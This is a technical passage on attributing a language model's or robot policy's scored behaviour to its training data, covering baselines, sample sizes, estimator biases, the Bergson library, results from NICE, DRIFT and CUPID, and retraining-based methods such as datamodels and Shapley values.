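The outputs are independent, so $b_i$ doesn't depend on output $i$ and adds no bias. This is the leave-one-out baseline, which *Back to Basics* (2024) credits to Kool and colleagues and recommends for training language models. Using the group mean instead multiplies the expected gradient by $(K-1)/K$, which is 0.75 here. Dividing the sum by $K-1$ instead of $K$, as in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), corrects this and raises Y's influence to 1.0. The factor doesn't affect the ranking if every prompt has the same number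 of outputs, but it's worth correcting if the numbers differ, because a prompt with two outputs gets a factor of 0.5 and one with sixteen gets 0.94.

Subtracting a baseline removes more noise when the scores are far from zero. For a training example whose similarities are unrelated to the scores, the variance of its estimated influence is proportional to the mean of the squared scores after any baseline is subtracted. If a judge's marks average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, that mean is 50 for raw marks and 1 for centred marks, so attribution with raw marks would need 50 times as many outputs for the same precision.

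Agia et al. and Wang et al. score successes +1 and failures −1 without subtracting a baseline. Up to a factor of two, this is equivalent to scoring them 1 and 0 and subtracting a fixed baseline of one half. At a 50% success rate, this takes no more samples than subtracting the mean, but at 90% it takes about 2.8 times as many for an equally precise estimate.

The mean isn't quite the best constant. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterning that uses the same estimator, derives the baseline with the lowest total variance:

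$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[s\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average score that gives more weight to outputs with large gradients. It differs from the plain mean only if the score is related to the size of the gradient, for example because long answers have larger gradients and score worse. For batches with only one output per prompt, *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) describes a leave-one-out mean over the other prompts in the batch. This is also unbiased, but it doesn't remove the noise from differences in prompt difficulty.

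### How many samples to draw

For a behaviour that is either present (score 1) or absent (score 0), with probability $p$, the influence becomes

$$\mathcal{I}(z)=p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[k\mid\text{present}]-\mathbb{E}[k\mid\text{absent}]\big).$$

The standard error of the estimated influence is roughly $\sigma_k\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, where $M$ is the total number of outputs and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the similarities. If the difference in the brackets is $d\sigma_k$, the estimate is roughly $d\sqrt{M\,p(1-p)}$ standard errors from zero.

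In a ranking of a million training examples, two or three standard errors aren't enough, because if a million unrelated examples had independent errors, the highest score would be almost five standard errors above zero by chance. The table shows roughly how many outputs are needed for an example with $d=0.5$ to reach five standard errors. It also shows the share of prompts whose outputs would all have the same score, assuming ten outputs per prompt and the same $p$ for every prompt.

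| Behaviour appears in | Outputs needed | Prompts with ten identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of outputs | 400 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 35% |
| 1% | 10,100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 100,100 | 99% |

Errors in the attribution scores aren't independent, because every training example is compared with the same noisy query gradient. Similar examples therefore move up or down the ranking together, and a group of related documents can reach the top by chance. This can look convincing because a coherent theme seems unlikely to be an accident. A good check is to split each prompt's outputs into two halves, compute a ranking from each half, and correlate the two rankings. This needs no retraining, but it detects only sampling noise.

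### When the behaviour is rare

If a behaviour appears in 1% of outputs, the chance that ten outputs all lack it is $0.99^{10}=0.904$. When they all lack it, their scores are all zero after centring, so about 90% of prompts contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent. They are common for ordinary accuracy too. Using 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, the paper calculates that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. The model had solved 11% of the problems either in all 64 attempts or in none.

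Silent prompts should stay in the average as zeros. Some training systems discard them and draw replacements, which is reasonable for training but distorts an attribution. With ten outputs per prompt, a prompt on which the behaviour appears 1% of the time is kept only about one time in ten, and its average contribution when kept is about ten times too large. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the individual centred scores in the kept groups are also too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. For example, if the true success rate is 0.01 but one output in a group of ten succeeds, the group mean is 0.1, so the success gets a centred score of 0.9 instead of 0.99. Keeping the silent groups in the average makes these errors cancel, apart from the factor $(K-1)/K$.

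The total number of outputs showing the behaviour matters much more than how they are distributed across prompts. With 10,000 outputs in total, going from 1,000 prompts with ten outputs each to 100 prompts with 100 each makes most prompts contribute to the estimate. But both designs yield about 100 outputs that show the behaviour, so the variance falls by only about 9%. The second design also covers only a tenth as many prompts.

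Drawing more outputs is the safest remedy, and for a rare behaviour it can require less computation than it seems. If the score is 0 or 1 and no baseline is subtracted, outputs with score 0 add nothing to the sum, so their gradients aren't needed. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of outputs, 10,000 samples must be drawn and scored, but only about 100 need gradients. The sum of those gradients is still divided by 10,000. The baseline would be only 0.01, so leaving it out raises the variance for unrelated examples by about 1%. This works only if the outputs come from the same distribution whose gradient is computed, since otherwise the omitted baseline term doesn't average to zero.

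Another option is to use a prompt that elicits the behaviour, which is part of the recipe that Quirke and colleagues describe. Raising the rate from 1% to 30% reduces the number of outputs needed by a factor of about 21. But the prompt also changes the metric. If a system prompt tells the model to be rude, the highest-ranked training data may be data that taught the model to follow system prompts. The ranking explains rudeness under that prompt, and only a retraining test with ordinary prompts can show whether it also explains spontaneous rudeness.

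Importance weights can, in principle, restore the original metric. If the outputs come from another distribution $q$, such as the same model with the eliciting prompt, then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y)}\,s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the ordinary prompt and $q$ must be able to produce every output that has a non-zero score under the original model. In the ideal case, $q$ makes the behaviour more frequent without changing the relative probabilities of the outputs that show it. Raising the rate from 1% to 50% in this way would cut the variance about fiftyfold.

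Importance weights usually vary more for long outputs, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten tokens, the effective sample size is about 67% of the number of samples. With 200 tokens, the log-weight has a variance of 8, and the effective sample size falls to $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, of that number. Ten thousand outputs would then be about as informative as three, because a few very large weights would determine the average. Capping the weights reduces the variance but reintroduces bias. Importance weighting is therefore practical for short answers or small changes in the distribution, but for long answers it's usually better to draw more samples from the original model.

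### What makes the estimate biased

Many errors come from reusing code written for reinforcement learning. A slightly wrong gradient can be acceptable in training if the model still improves, but attributions computed with it are for a different metric.

**Temperature and truncation.** If the outputs were sampled at temperature $\tau$, the log-probabilities in the gradient must use the same temperature. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability 0.80 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, this rises to 0.94. Someone who samples at 0.5 but differentiates the temperature-1 log-probabilities gets an unweighted average gradient of

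$$0.94\times0.2-0.06\times0.8=0.14$$

with respect to the margin, where it should be zero. Training data that merely make the model more confident in its usual answer then get credit for it. For a one-token answer, subtracting the mean score removes this error and leaves the correct gradient multiplied by $\tau$. In longer answers the error differs from token to token, depending on the text so far, and no constant baseline can remove it.

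Truncated sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, has the same problem. The gradient has to be computed from the rescaled probabilities of the remaining tokens. Even then, the set of excluded tokens changes abruptly as the parameters change, so the expected score has small jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. Sampling without truncation is simplest unless the deployed system truncates.

**Length normalisation.** Training code often divides each output's log-probability by its number of tokens. With raw scores, the result is exactly the gradient of the expected score per token, $\mathbb{E}[s/|y|]$. A correct answer of 100 tokens counts four times as much as one of 400, so data that teach brevity appear to improve accuracy. With centred scores, wrong answers have negative weights, and the division makes long wrong answers count less than short ones, so data that teach the model to ramble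 when it is wrong appear less harmful than they are.

Liu and colleagues found this normalisation in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models on scored groups of outputs. They also examined five open-source implementations of an older method, PPO, and found it in all of them. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. In their experiments it substantially shortened incorrect answers, which suggests the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

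**Dividing by the standard deviation.** GRPO also divides the centred scores by the standard deviation of the group's scores. On a single prompt with many samples, this only rescales the gradient. Over many prompts, it changes their relative weights, as pass@k does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of eight outputs that split seven to one. Their standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the division scales up the nearly unanimous group's scores more.

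Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong scores and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces the success rate $p$ with $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question that the model answers correctly 5% or 95% of the time therefore gets a weight of 4.6, while one at 50% gets 2. On their mathematics problems, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. The distortion also depends on group size, and with eight outputs a question at 5% gets only about half of its large-group weight. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this distortion because the factor $(K-1)/K$ is the same at every success rate.

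The division does more damage when a judge gives graded marks. A prompt whose outputs get marks between 6.9 and 7.1 ends up with the same spread of scores as one whose marks range from 1 to 9. If the small differences are judge noise, the division amplifies that noise.

**Outputs from another model.** Stored outputs from an earlier checkpoint, a different model or a human-written answer key aren't samples from $\pi_\theta$. Weighting them by their scores without importance weights gives the gradient of a surrogate, which measures how readily the model would produce those particular good answers and avoid those particular bad ones. This surrogate can be useful, like the preference losses discussed earlier, but it needs the same tests as any other. Changing the baseline here also changes the expected ranking.

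Setting every score to 1 and computing the average gradient without a baseline can reveal most of these mismatches. If the samples match the gradient, the average's norm should roughly halve when the number of outputs quadruples. If the norm levels off instead, something is wrong with the temperature, truncation, length normalisation or source of the outputs. This test can't detect division by the standard deviation, which affects only the scores.

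### Reward-weighted queries in Bergson

Bergson, an open-source library by Quirke and colleagues, implements this procedure for a dataset of prompts, outputs and scores. According to its *Gradient Collection* documentation, when the `reward_column` setting names the score column, the library computes gradients from an advantage estimate based on Dr. GRPO. It groups the outputs by prompt and subtracts each prompt's mean score, without dividing by the standard deviation. The `build` command can average or sum these gradients into one query gradient, which the `score` command compares with every training example. A Hessian approximation is optional.

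Bergson's defaults avoid some of the biases above, in particular by summing each text's token losses instead of averaging them. The documented settings for computing gradients don't include a sampling temperature, so it's safest to sample at temperature 1 without truncation. The shortcut of computing gradients only for outputs that show a rare behaviour won't work with the reward column. If the user deletes the other outputs, the scores within each remaining group are identical, and centring turns them all into zeros.

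Bergson offers an option to scale gradients to length 1. Scaling the final query gradient doesn't change the ranking, but scaling each output's gradient before averaging would discard the size of the centred score and keep only its sign. In a group with one success in ten, the success has a centred score of 0.9 and each failure has −0.1, so the success and the nine failures have equal total weight. After scaling, the failures together would have nine times the weight of the success.

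Bergson can also skip outputs without a score. This is harmless if the judge fails at random, for example because a request timed out. But if the judge refuses to score the most harmful outputs, skipping them removes the behaviour under investigation, and the ranking then explains the average score of only the outputs that the judge scored.

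## What score-weighted attribution has achieved

Three research groups have ranked training data by score-weighted gradients, trained on the highest-ranked data and measured whether the metric improved. NICE, by Jingtan Wang and colleagues, selects instruction-tuning data for language models. DRIFT, by Zefan Wang and colleagues, refines the data of language models that have finished training. CUPID, by Agia and colleagues, selects demonstrations for robots. All three groups report that their method produced better models than the alternatives they tried. CUPID's gains reached tens of percentage points, while DRIFT's averaged about one point.

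### Instruction data selected by score

NICE computes the usual loss gradient for each training example but replaces the validation loss with a score-function estimate. The score can be the pass rate of generated code or the output of a reward model, a network that rates answers. A reward model needs no reference answers, so prompts alone can define the target.

Jingtan Wang and colleagues report that NICE outperformed selection by next-token loss in a range of settings, and that models trained on the subsets it selected were often better than models trained on the full dataset. Only a comparison with random subsets of the same size can show that NICE's ranking was responsible for the improvement over the full dataset.

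DataFlex's *NICE Data Selector* (2025), the guide to an open-source implementation, describes how the software selects training data. After a short warm-up, the software compresses each training example's gradient to 4,096 numbers. It then generates answers to each validation prompt, scores them with a reward model, and compresses the resulting policy gradient in the same way. It scales all the gradients to the same length and ranks training examples by how similar their gradients are, on average, to those of the validation prompts. It trains on the highest-ranked examples, then repeats the process.

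By default, DataFlex generates only four answers per prompt. If the model succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time and the score is pass or fail, all four answers get the same score 66% of the time. Unless the software subtracts a baseline, the gradient for such a prompt is mostly noise, and scaling it to a common length gives it as much weight as the gradient for an informative prompt. With few samples, it is therefore better to centre the scores and leave the validation gradients unscaled.

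DRIFT addresses a harder case, because its two models had already trained on all the candidate data until the loss stopped falling. The models were Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a general instruction-following model with 1.92 million training examples, and OpenR1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model with 349,000. The target was correct answers to about 8,500 validation questions on mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. Zefan Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Olmo3 and eight from OpenR1. They weighted correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1, ranked the original training data, and continued training on the top 10%.

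The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Four match the sources of the validation questions, and the other four were not used in the ranking. Every selection method had the same 10% budget.

| Data for further training | Olmo3, all eight | Olmo3, four unseen | OpenR1, all eight | OpenR1, four unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.17 | 25.49 | 57.23 | 46.24 |
| Random | 38.88 | 25.04 | 57.40 | 46.65 |
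| BM25 (keyword search) | 39.59 | 26.15 | 57.32 | 46.54 |
| LESS | 37.43 | 23.65 | 57.28 | 46.44 |
| Influence on reference answers | 38.73 | 24.97 | 57.85 | 47.69 |
| The model's own correct answers | 37.72 | 23.59 | 49.33 | 36.39 |
| DRIFT | 40.12 | 26.63 | 58.66 | 48.73 |

DRIFT has the highest average in every column, but its lead is small. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, it beats the next-best method by 0.53 points for Olmo3 and 0.81 for OpenR1. The table has no error bars. If scores from repeated training runs varied independently on each benchmark with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two eight-benchmark averages would have a standard error of 0.5 points. Either lead alone could then be luck, although leading on both makes that less likely.

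The OpenR1 gains also came mostly from benchmarks that the ranking didn't target. More than half of the total gain came from one unseen programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which rose from 43.86% to 50.21%. The average gain on the four target benchmarks was about 0.4 points, and accuracy on MATH fell slightly, from 90.98% to 90.82%. The overall gain is useful to someone who wants a better model, but it is weak evidence that the attributions predicted the target metric. The Olmo3 results are stronger evidence, with an average gain of 0.76 points on the target benchmarks.

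Training the models directly on their own correct answers made both worse, and OpenR1 lost almost eight points. Zefan Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to a small set of questions. Answers of the same kind were useful for ranking examples in a much larger and more varied dataset.

### Why the model's own answers make good targets

As mentioned earlier, Zefan Wang and colleagues prefer the model's own answers to reference answers because influence functions need small parameter changes. Their analysis asks how the parameters would move if the model fitted a validation answer while paying a penalty for moving away from its current state. To first order, the movement is

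$$\Delta\theta\approx-\tau H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{val}},\theta),$$

where $\tau$ sets how weak the penalty is. For the model's own unweighted answers this averages to zero, by the identity that justifies baselines. The averaged and compressed validation gradient for Olmo3 had a length of 5.495 with reference answers and 0.092 with the model's own signed answers. For OpenR1 the lengths were 0.337 and 0.008.

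This doesn't explain why the ranking would improve. Influence is linear in the validation gradient, so dividing that gradient by 60 divides every score by 60 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the parameter change caused by reweighting a training example has to be small, and that change doesn't depend on the validation target. A better reason to use the model's own answers is that, weighted by their scores, they can be used to estimate the gradient of sampled accuracy, whereas the loss on reference answers is a surrogate for accuracy.

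Their ablations support this second explanation. Each row below uses a different ranking target, and the figures are averages over all eight benchmarks.

| Target for the ranking | Olmo3 | OpenR1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reference answer | 38.66 | 57.66 |
| One correct answer from the model | 39.35 | 57.87 |
| All correct answers from the model | 39.59 | 57.87 |
| One correct (+1) and one incorrect (−1) | 39.82 | 57.48 |
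| Up to 8 answers, weighted +1 or −1 | 40.02 | 58.66 |
| Up to 32 answers, weighted +1 or −1 | 40.12 | – |
| All answers, all weighted +1 | 38.86 | 57.75 |

The study's clearest evidence that the scores themselves improve the selection comes from giving every answer a weight of +1, which removes the scores and, in theory, all information about which data matter. Olmo3 averaged 38.86% with data selected this way, compared with 38.88% with randomly selected data. OpenR1 did slightly better than with random data but lost most of DRIFT's advantage.

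Using only correct answers also worked less well than using both correct and incorrect ones, although with enough samples, weights of 1 and 0 should give roughly the same ranking as +1 and −1. Noise is one possible reason. Another is that Zefan Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. If they computed gradients at temperature 1, the mismatch would bias the ranking towards data that merely raise the model's confidence, and the negative weights would cancel part of that bias. Subtracting each question's mean score would cancel more of it and also reduce noise, especially for OpenR1, which already solves about 91% of the MATH test problems.

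On three of the four target benchmarks (BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro), the final test used greedy decoding, while the ranking came from sampled answers. So even here, the attributed metric was a surrogate for the reported one.

### Correcting for gradient length

An influence score is a product that includes the training example's gradient, so an example with a very large gradient can rank near the top even if the gradient's direction has little to do with the target. One Olmo3 training example asks for sitcom ideas, and its response is only a placeholder saying the content is still to be determined. Without a correction, this example ranked in the top 0.004% of the data.

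The usual remedy is cosine similarity, which divides each score by the length of the training gradient. Zefan Wang and colleagues found that scores often grow faster than in proportion to length. For each subject they fit a straight line,

$$\log|S(z)|\approx\alpha+\beta\log\|\phi(z)\|,$$

where $S$ is the raw score and $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of training example $z$. They then divide the score by $\|\phi(z)\|^{\beta}$, which removes the trend and keeps the sign. Cosine similarity corresponds to $\beta=1$. Because very short gradients would get inflated scores, they leave out the 10% of examples with the shortest.

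For OpenR1, $\beta$ was between 0.92 and 1.24, so the correction was close to cosine similarity. For Olmo3, it was between 2.00 and 2.30. At $\beta=2.2$, a gradient twice as long goes with a score about 4.6 times as large. The correction moved the sitcom example down to the top 25%, while cosine similarity left it in the top 1.7%.

Better models after selection are a more useful test than a few bad examples.

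| Correction | Olmo3, all eight | Olmo3, four unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.26 | 26.35 |
| Correction for response length | 39.57 | 26.62 |
| Cosine similarity | 39.98 | 26.58 |
| One $\beta$ for all subjects | 39.91 | 26.37 |
| Separate $\beta$ for each subject | 40.12 | 26.63 |

Cosine similarity provided 0.72 of the 0.86 points gained on the eight benchmarks. Fitting a single $\beta$ did slightly worse than cosine similarity, and fitting one per subject did slightly better. These differences are too small to justify the extra complexity, at least for a first attempt.

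There is also a statistical reason to divide each score by the length of the training example's gradient. Every score uses the same noisy estimate of the metric's gradient, and the resulting error is roughly proportional to that length. Without the division, examples whose scores are large by chance therefore collect at the top of the ranking. Dividing by length makes the errors similar in size.

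A larger exponent is harder to justify. The raw score equals the cosine times the two gradients' lengths, so a $\beta$ of 2.2 means longer gradients tend to have larger cosines with the target. The correction removes that trend too, along with any real relevance it reflects.

Any such correction changes the meaning of the score. An outlier with a long gradient may move the model further than an ordinary example, and the original influence formula includes this effect. After the correction, the score can rank data for further training, but it no longer estimates how much removing the example would change accuracy.

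### The best-rated demonstrations and the best robot policy

For robots, each outcome depends on a long series of actions. Agia and colleagues therefore split a demonstration's influence on the expected return into influences between single actions:

$$\mathcal{I}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}k\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau$ is one $H$-step attempt by the robot, and $R(\tau)$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The action influence $k$ measures how training on the demonstrator's action $a$ in state $s$ affects the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ in state $s'$. Action influences alone show which demonstrations led the robot to act as it did, and the return $R(\tau)$ adds whether the attempt succeeded.

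The simulated tests used three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark with demonstrations of varying quality. Agia and colleagues used 300 demonstrations per task, each with a quality label. They used 100 rollouts to rank the demonstrations, then either removed some from a random two-thirds of the data or added new ones to a random third. They averaged results over three seeds.

A competing method, DemInf, looks for diverse and predictable demonstrations without running the robot. When filtering, it kept the demonstrations rated highest for quality. But policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections succeeded at least as often, possibly because some tasks tolerate imprecise movements, so a policy can also learn from clumsy demonstrations.

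Quality was still useful as a second criterion. Agia and colleagues averaged CUPID's score with a measure that penalises demonstrations whose actions have extreme influences. Selecting data by this average gave the highest success rates in simulation, and in three of five settings it beat an oracle that used the quality labels. On the two-armed Transport task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations, selected this way, outperformed the official version of the same type of policy.

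How much filtering could help depended on the task. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate, so there would have been little to filter out even with a perfect ranking. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance.

CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport, as judged by the quality of the demonstrations selected. Singling out one example in a million takes far more, hundreds or thousands of outputs, but CUPID only has to separate better from worse among a few hundred demonstrations. At a 50% success rate, the score of a demonstration with $d=0.5$, the effect size used in the earlier table of sample sizes, is about 1.8 standard errors from zero after 50 rollouts. That is too weak to trust the score of one demonstration but enough to improve a selection of a hundred.

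Agia and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real Franka robot arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations each. They used 25 rollouts for the ranking and 25 to test each new policy.

| Task | Problem in the data | Success before | Success with CUPID | Effect of adding the quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-8 (tying a knot in a rope) | Some demonstrations are poor | – | Improved by 38% on average | Further improvement |
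| TuckBox (moving a bin under a shelf-like receptacle) | Most show a strategy that later fails | 0% | 84–88% | Policy returned to the failing strategy |
| Bookshelf (pulling out a book) | Background colour is linked to the direction of pull | 44% | 84% | Almost no gain |

The Bookshelf task best demonstrates that outcome scores can be used to find a hidden cause. The robot should pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the training data, a white background appeared more often with horizontal pulls, so the robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background and made the upper book fall.

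Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell successful states from failed ones, appeared to attribute failures to the upper book. CUPID identified the horizontal demonstrations with a white background. Its success rate was 84% in 25 test attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%, so the improvement over 44% is probably real.

Data selected using the small policies also improved π0, a general-purpose robot model, when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on Figure-8 and TuckBox. Poor demonstrations and unreliable strategies can hurt many policies, so data ranked with a small policy can be used to train a large one. This saves computation, because calculating the influences for a policy takes about as much computation as training it.

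### When every attempt fails

In TuckBox, the robot could slide a bin into place or pick it up and reposition it first, and the data contained twice as many demonstrations of sliding. Before testing, Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, which raises a theoretical problem because CUPID had no successes to work from. Agia and colleagues say CUPID still worked because it links failures to the demonstrations that influenced them, so it needs no successes.

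However, if a policy always fails, its expected return is always −1. Giving one demonstration slightly more weight doesn't change this, so every demonstration's exact influence is zero. The score-function estimate also averages to zero when every score is the same, whatever states the robot reaches, so the shifted weight doesn't alter the result. The estimate must therefore have reflected something other than the gradient of the success rate.

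The formulas suggest two explanations, though both are inferences, not results from the study. The simpler one is sampling noise. With only 25 rollouts, the average isn't exactly zero, and the noise could have pushed all the sliding demonstrations down the ranking together, or equally have pushed them up. CUPID worked both for removing demonstrations and for adding new ones. If the noise in those two experiments was independent, it would have shifted the rankings in the right direction in both about one time in four.

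The other explanation is that the zero-average identity holds for exact log-probabilities but not, in general, for the approximation Agia and colleagues used. They tested diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and turn them into a robot action by removing noise step by step. The log-probabilities of these actions are hard to compute, so the researchers substituted the training loss of the noise-removing network, a common approximation.

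The estimate can then have a consistent direction even when every score is −1. It gives low ranks to demonstrations that help the network reproduce the robot's failed actions. Those would mostly be sliding demonstrations, so removing them increases the share that show the alternative. On this explanation, CUPID simply reduced training on demonstrations that resembled the failed behaviour.

The rule worked because the data also contained a strategy that succeeded, picking up the bin. It would have ranked the demonstrations the same way if that strategy had failed too. The rule isn't the gradient of the success rate. If failures scored 0 instead of −1, every influence would be zero and there would be no ranking, although the goal would be the same. If all 25 sliding attempts had succeeded, the estimate would have reversed and favored adding sliding demonstrations, although the exact gradient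 would again be zero.

When a policy always fails, the rule could help decide what to try next, but the scores do not measure effects on success. Training a second policy on a more balanced mixture and collecting some successful rollouts would make it possible to compare successes with failures.

### Better models and wrong examples

A selection method can improve a model even if it is wrong about many individual examples. Suppose the scores and the true effects of the training examples are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2. The top 10% by score then have true effects averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, although about 36% of them are worse than the average example. For Olmo3, the top 10% is about 190,000 examples, so the errors largely average out. Someone who wants to know why the model gives a particular answer may inspect only the top five examples, which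 are too few for the errors to average out.

DRIFT's own illustration shows the risk. For a question about making a piecewise function continuous, its highest-ranked training example is a word problem about a mainframe computer that involves solving

$$2x^3-5x^2+4x-13\ge0.$$

Zefan Wang and colleagues say the example uses the same method as the validation question, turning constraints into equations and working through them step by step, but the example's answer is wrong. It gives two separate intervals as the solution, whereas the cubic has only one real root, between 2 and 3, and the inequality holds from that root upwards. The example may still help the model by teaching a style of working, but only a retraining test could show that. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some malformed examples keep high scores after the length correction.

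It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from using the metric's own scores. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* finds that studies in this area use very different data budgets, often omit the untuned model as a baseline, and frequently change several components at once. It also finds that gradient-based selection works best with small budgets and that its advantage shrinks as the budget grows.

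DRIFT includes the untuned model, and its ablations separate several components, but its main comparison with ordinary influence functions changes the target answers, the weights and the length correction all at once. CUPID's baselines rank demonstrations by quality or by similarity to successful attempts. None uses influence on a demonstration loss, the surrogate that Dass and colleagues found nearly as good as real success rates in simulation. So CUPID's results show that outcomes help in choosing robot data, but not that 25 to 100 scored rollouts work better than a smooth surrogate.

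A fair comparison of loss-based and score-weighted attribution would change only the target, keeping the gradients, compression, length correction and selection rule the same. One ranking would use the loss on reference answers or demonstrations, and the other would use scored rollouts. Training models with several seeds on each selection, and on random selections of the same size, would show how much the scores improve the selection. Testing the predicted effects of individual examples or small groups requires removing them and retraining.

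## Retraining and other routes that never differentiate the metric

Retraining works with any metric, including greedy accuracy and a human panel's verdict, because it needs only the finished model's score. But it requires training many models. Even one run per example is too few if chance differences between runs are larger than the example's effect.

### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use every training run for every example. They wanted to know how much each training image changes a classifier's chance of getting a given test image right, so they defined influence directly on correct classification:

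$$\text{infl}(i,x)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{all data}]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{all data except }i].$$

The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the starting parameters. Leave-one-out retraining would take millions of runs to estimate this for 50,000 images with a standard deviation below 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang's alternative, subsample-and-retrain, trains each model on a random 70% of the data. The estimated influence of a training image on a test image is the share of models trained with the training image that classify the test image correctly, minus the same share among models trained without it. Every estimate uses the same models, so the number of training runs doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet.

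With 2,000 models, the standard error of each estimate is at most 2.4 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 points, over six standard errors. They also required the training image to be memorised, meaning that leaving it out of training lowered the model's chance of predicting its label by at least 25 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images (2.9%). Of these test images, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. A single training image can therefore affect whether a model classifies a test image correctly, but Feldman and Zhang could show this for only a small minority of test images.

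### The inclusion-probability identity

Random inclusion also makes the expected metric differentiable. Suppose example $i$ enters the training set with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Let $m_i$ be 1 if it enters and 0 if it doesn't, and let $V(S)$ be the metric of a model trained on the resulting set $S$. The expected metric is $F(p)=\mathbb{E}[V(S)]$. The score-function identity applies here with a random training set in the place of a random answer:

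$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}&=\mathbb{E}\Big[V(S)\,\frac{\partial\log P(S)}{\partial p_i}\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\Big[V(S)\Big(\frac{m_i}{p_i}-\frac{1-m_i}{1-p_i}\Big)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}[V(S)\mid i\in S]-\mathbb{E}[V(S)\mid i\notin S].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because $P(S)$ contains a factor $p_i$ if the example is present and $1-p_i$ if it is absent. In the last line, dividing by $p_i$ turns an average over all training sets into an average over those that contain the example, and dividing by $1-p_i$ does the same for those that don't. The derivative is the mean score with the example minus the mean score without it. *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (Bian, Rong and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result by expanding the sum over all subsets.

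The derivation never differentiates $V$, so each individual score can be 0 or 1. The derivative gives the exact effect of changing one example's probability by any amount, because $F$ is linear in each $p_i$ when the others are fixed. Extrapolating to the complete removal of one example therefore introduces no error here, although it makes influence functions fail for accuracy. Extrapolation can be wrong when several probabilities change together, because the examples' effects can depend on one another.

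Datamodels estimate the same quantity by regression. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that an example's coefficient in the best-fitting linear datamodel equals the metric's mean when the example is in the training set minus its mean when the example is left out, whatever inclusion probability the examples share. The proof doesn't require a smooth metric, so a regression on correctness, instead of the margin that Ilyas and colleagues used, would still estimate a meaningful average effect.

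Regression improves on a plain difference of means by accounting for which other examples were in each training set. For large datasets it also needs a penalty that favours sparse solutions. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, regression on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty gave better predictions than regression on 300,000 models without one. Saunshi and colleagues show that the penalty shrinks every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero. This suits a metric that depends on a few examples, but it erases an effect spread thinly over thousands of examples.

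Adding up coefficients to predict the effect of removing a group requires the effects to be roughly additive. Image margins met this condition on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. However, Saunshi and colleagues found that the linear fit was worse for test images with margins near zero, whose answers change most easily.

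### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values

An example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, and the inclusion probability $p$ determines how much of the other data is present. As $p$ approaches 1, all of it is present and the difference becomes the leave-one-out effect. At $p=1/2$, every subset is equally likely and the difference is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. Averaging the difference over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, as *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) explains. Shapley values sum to the full model's score minus the score with no data, which is useful when several data owners have to share a payment.

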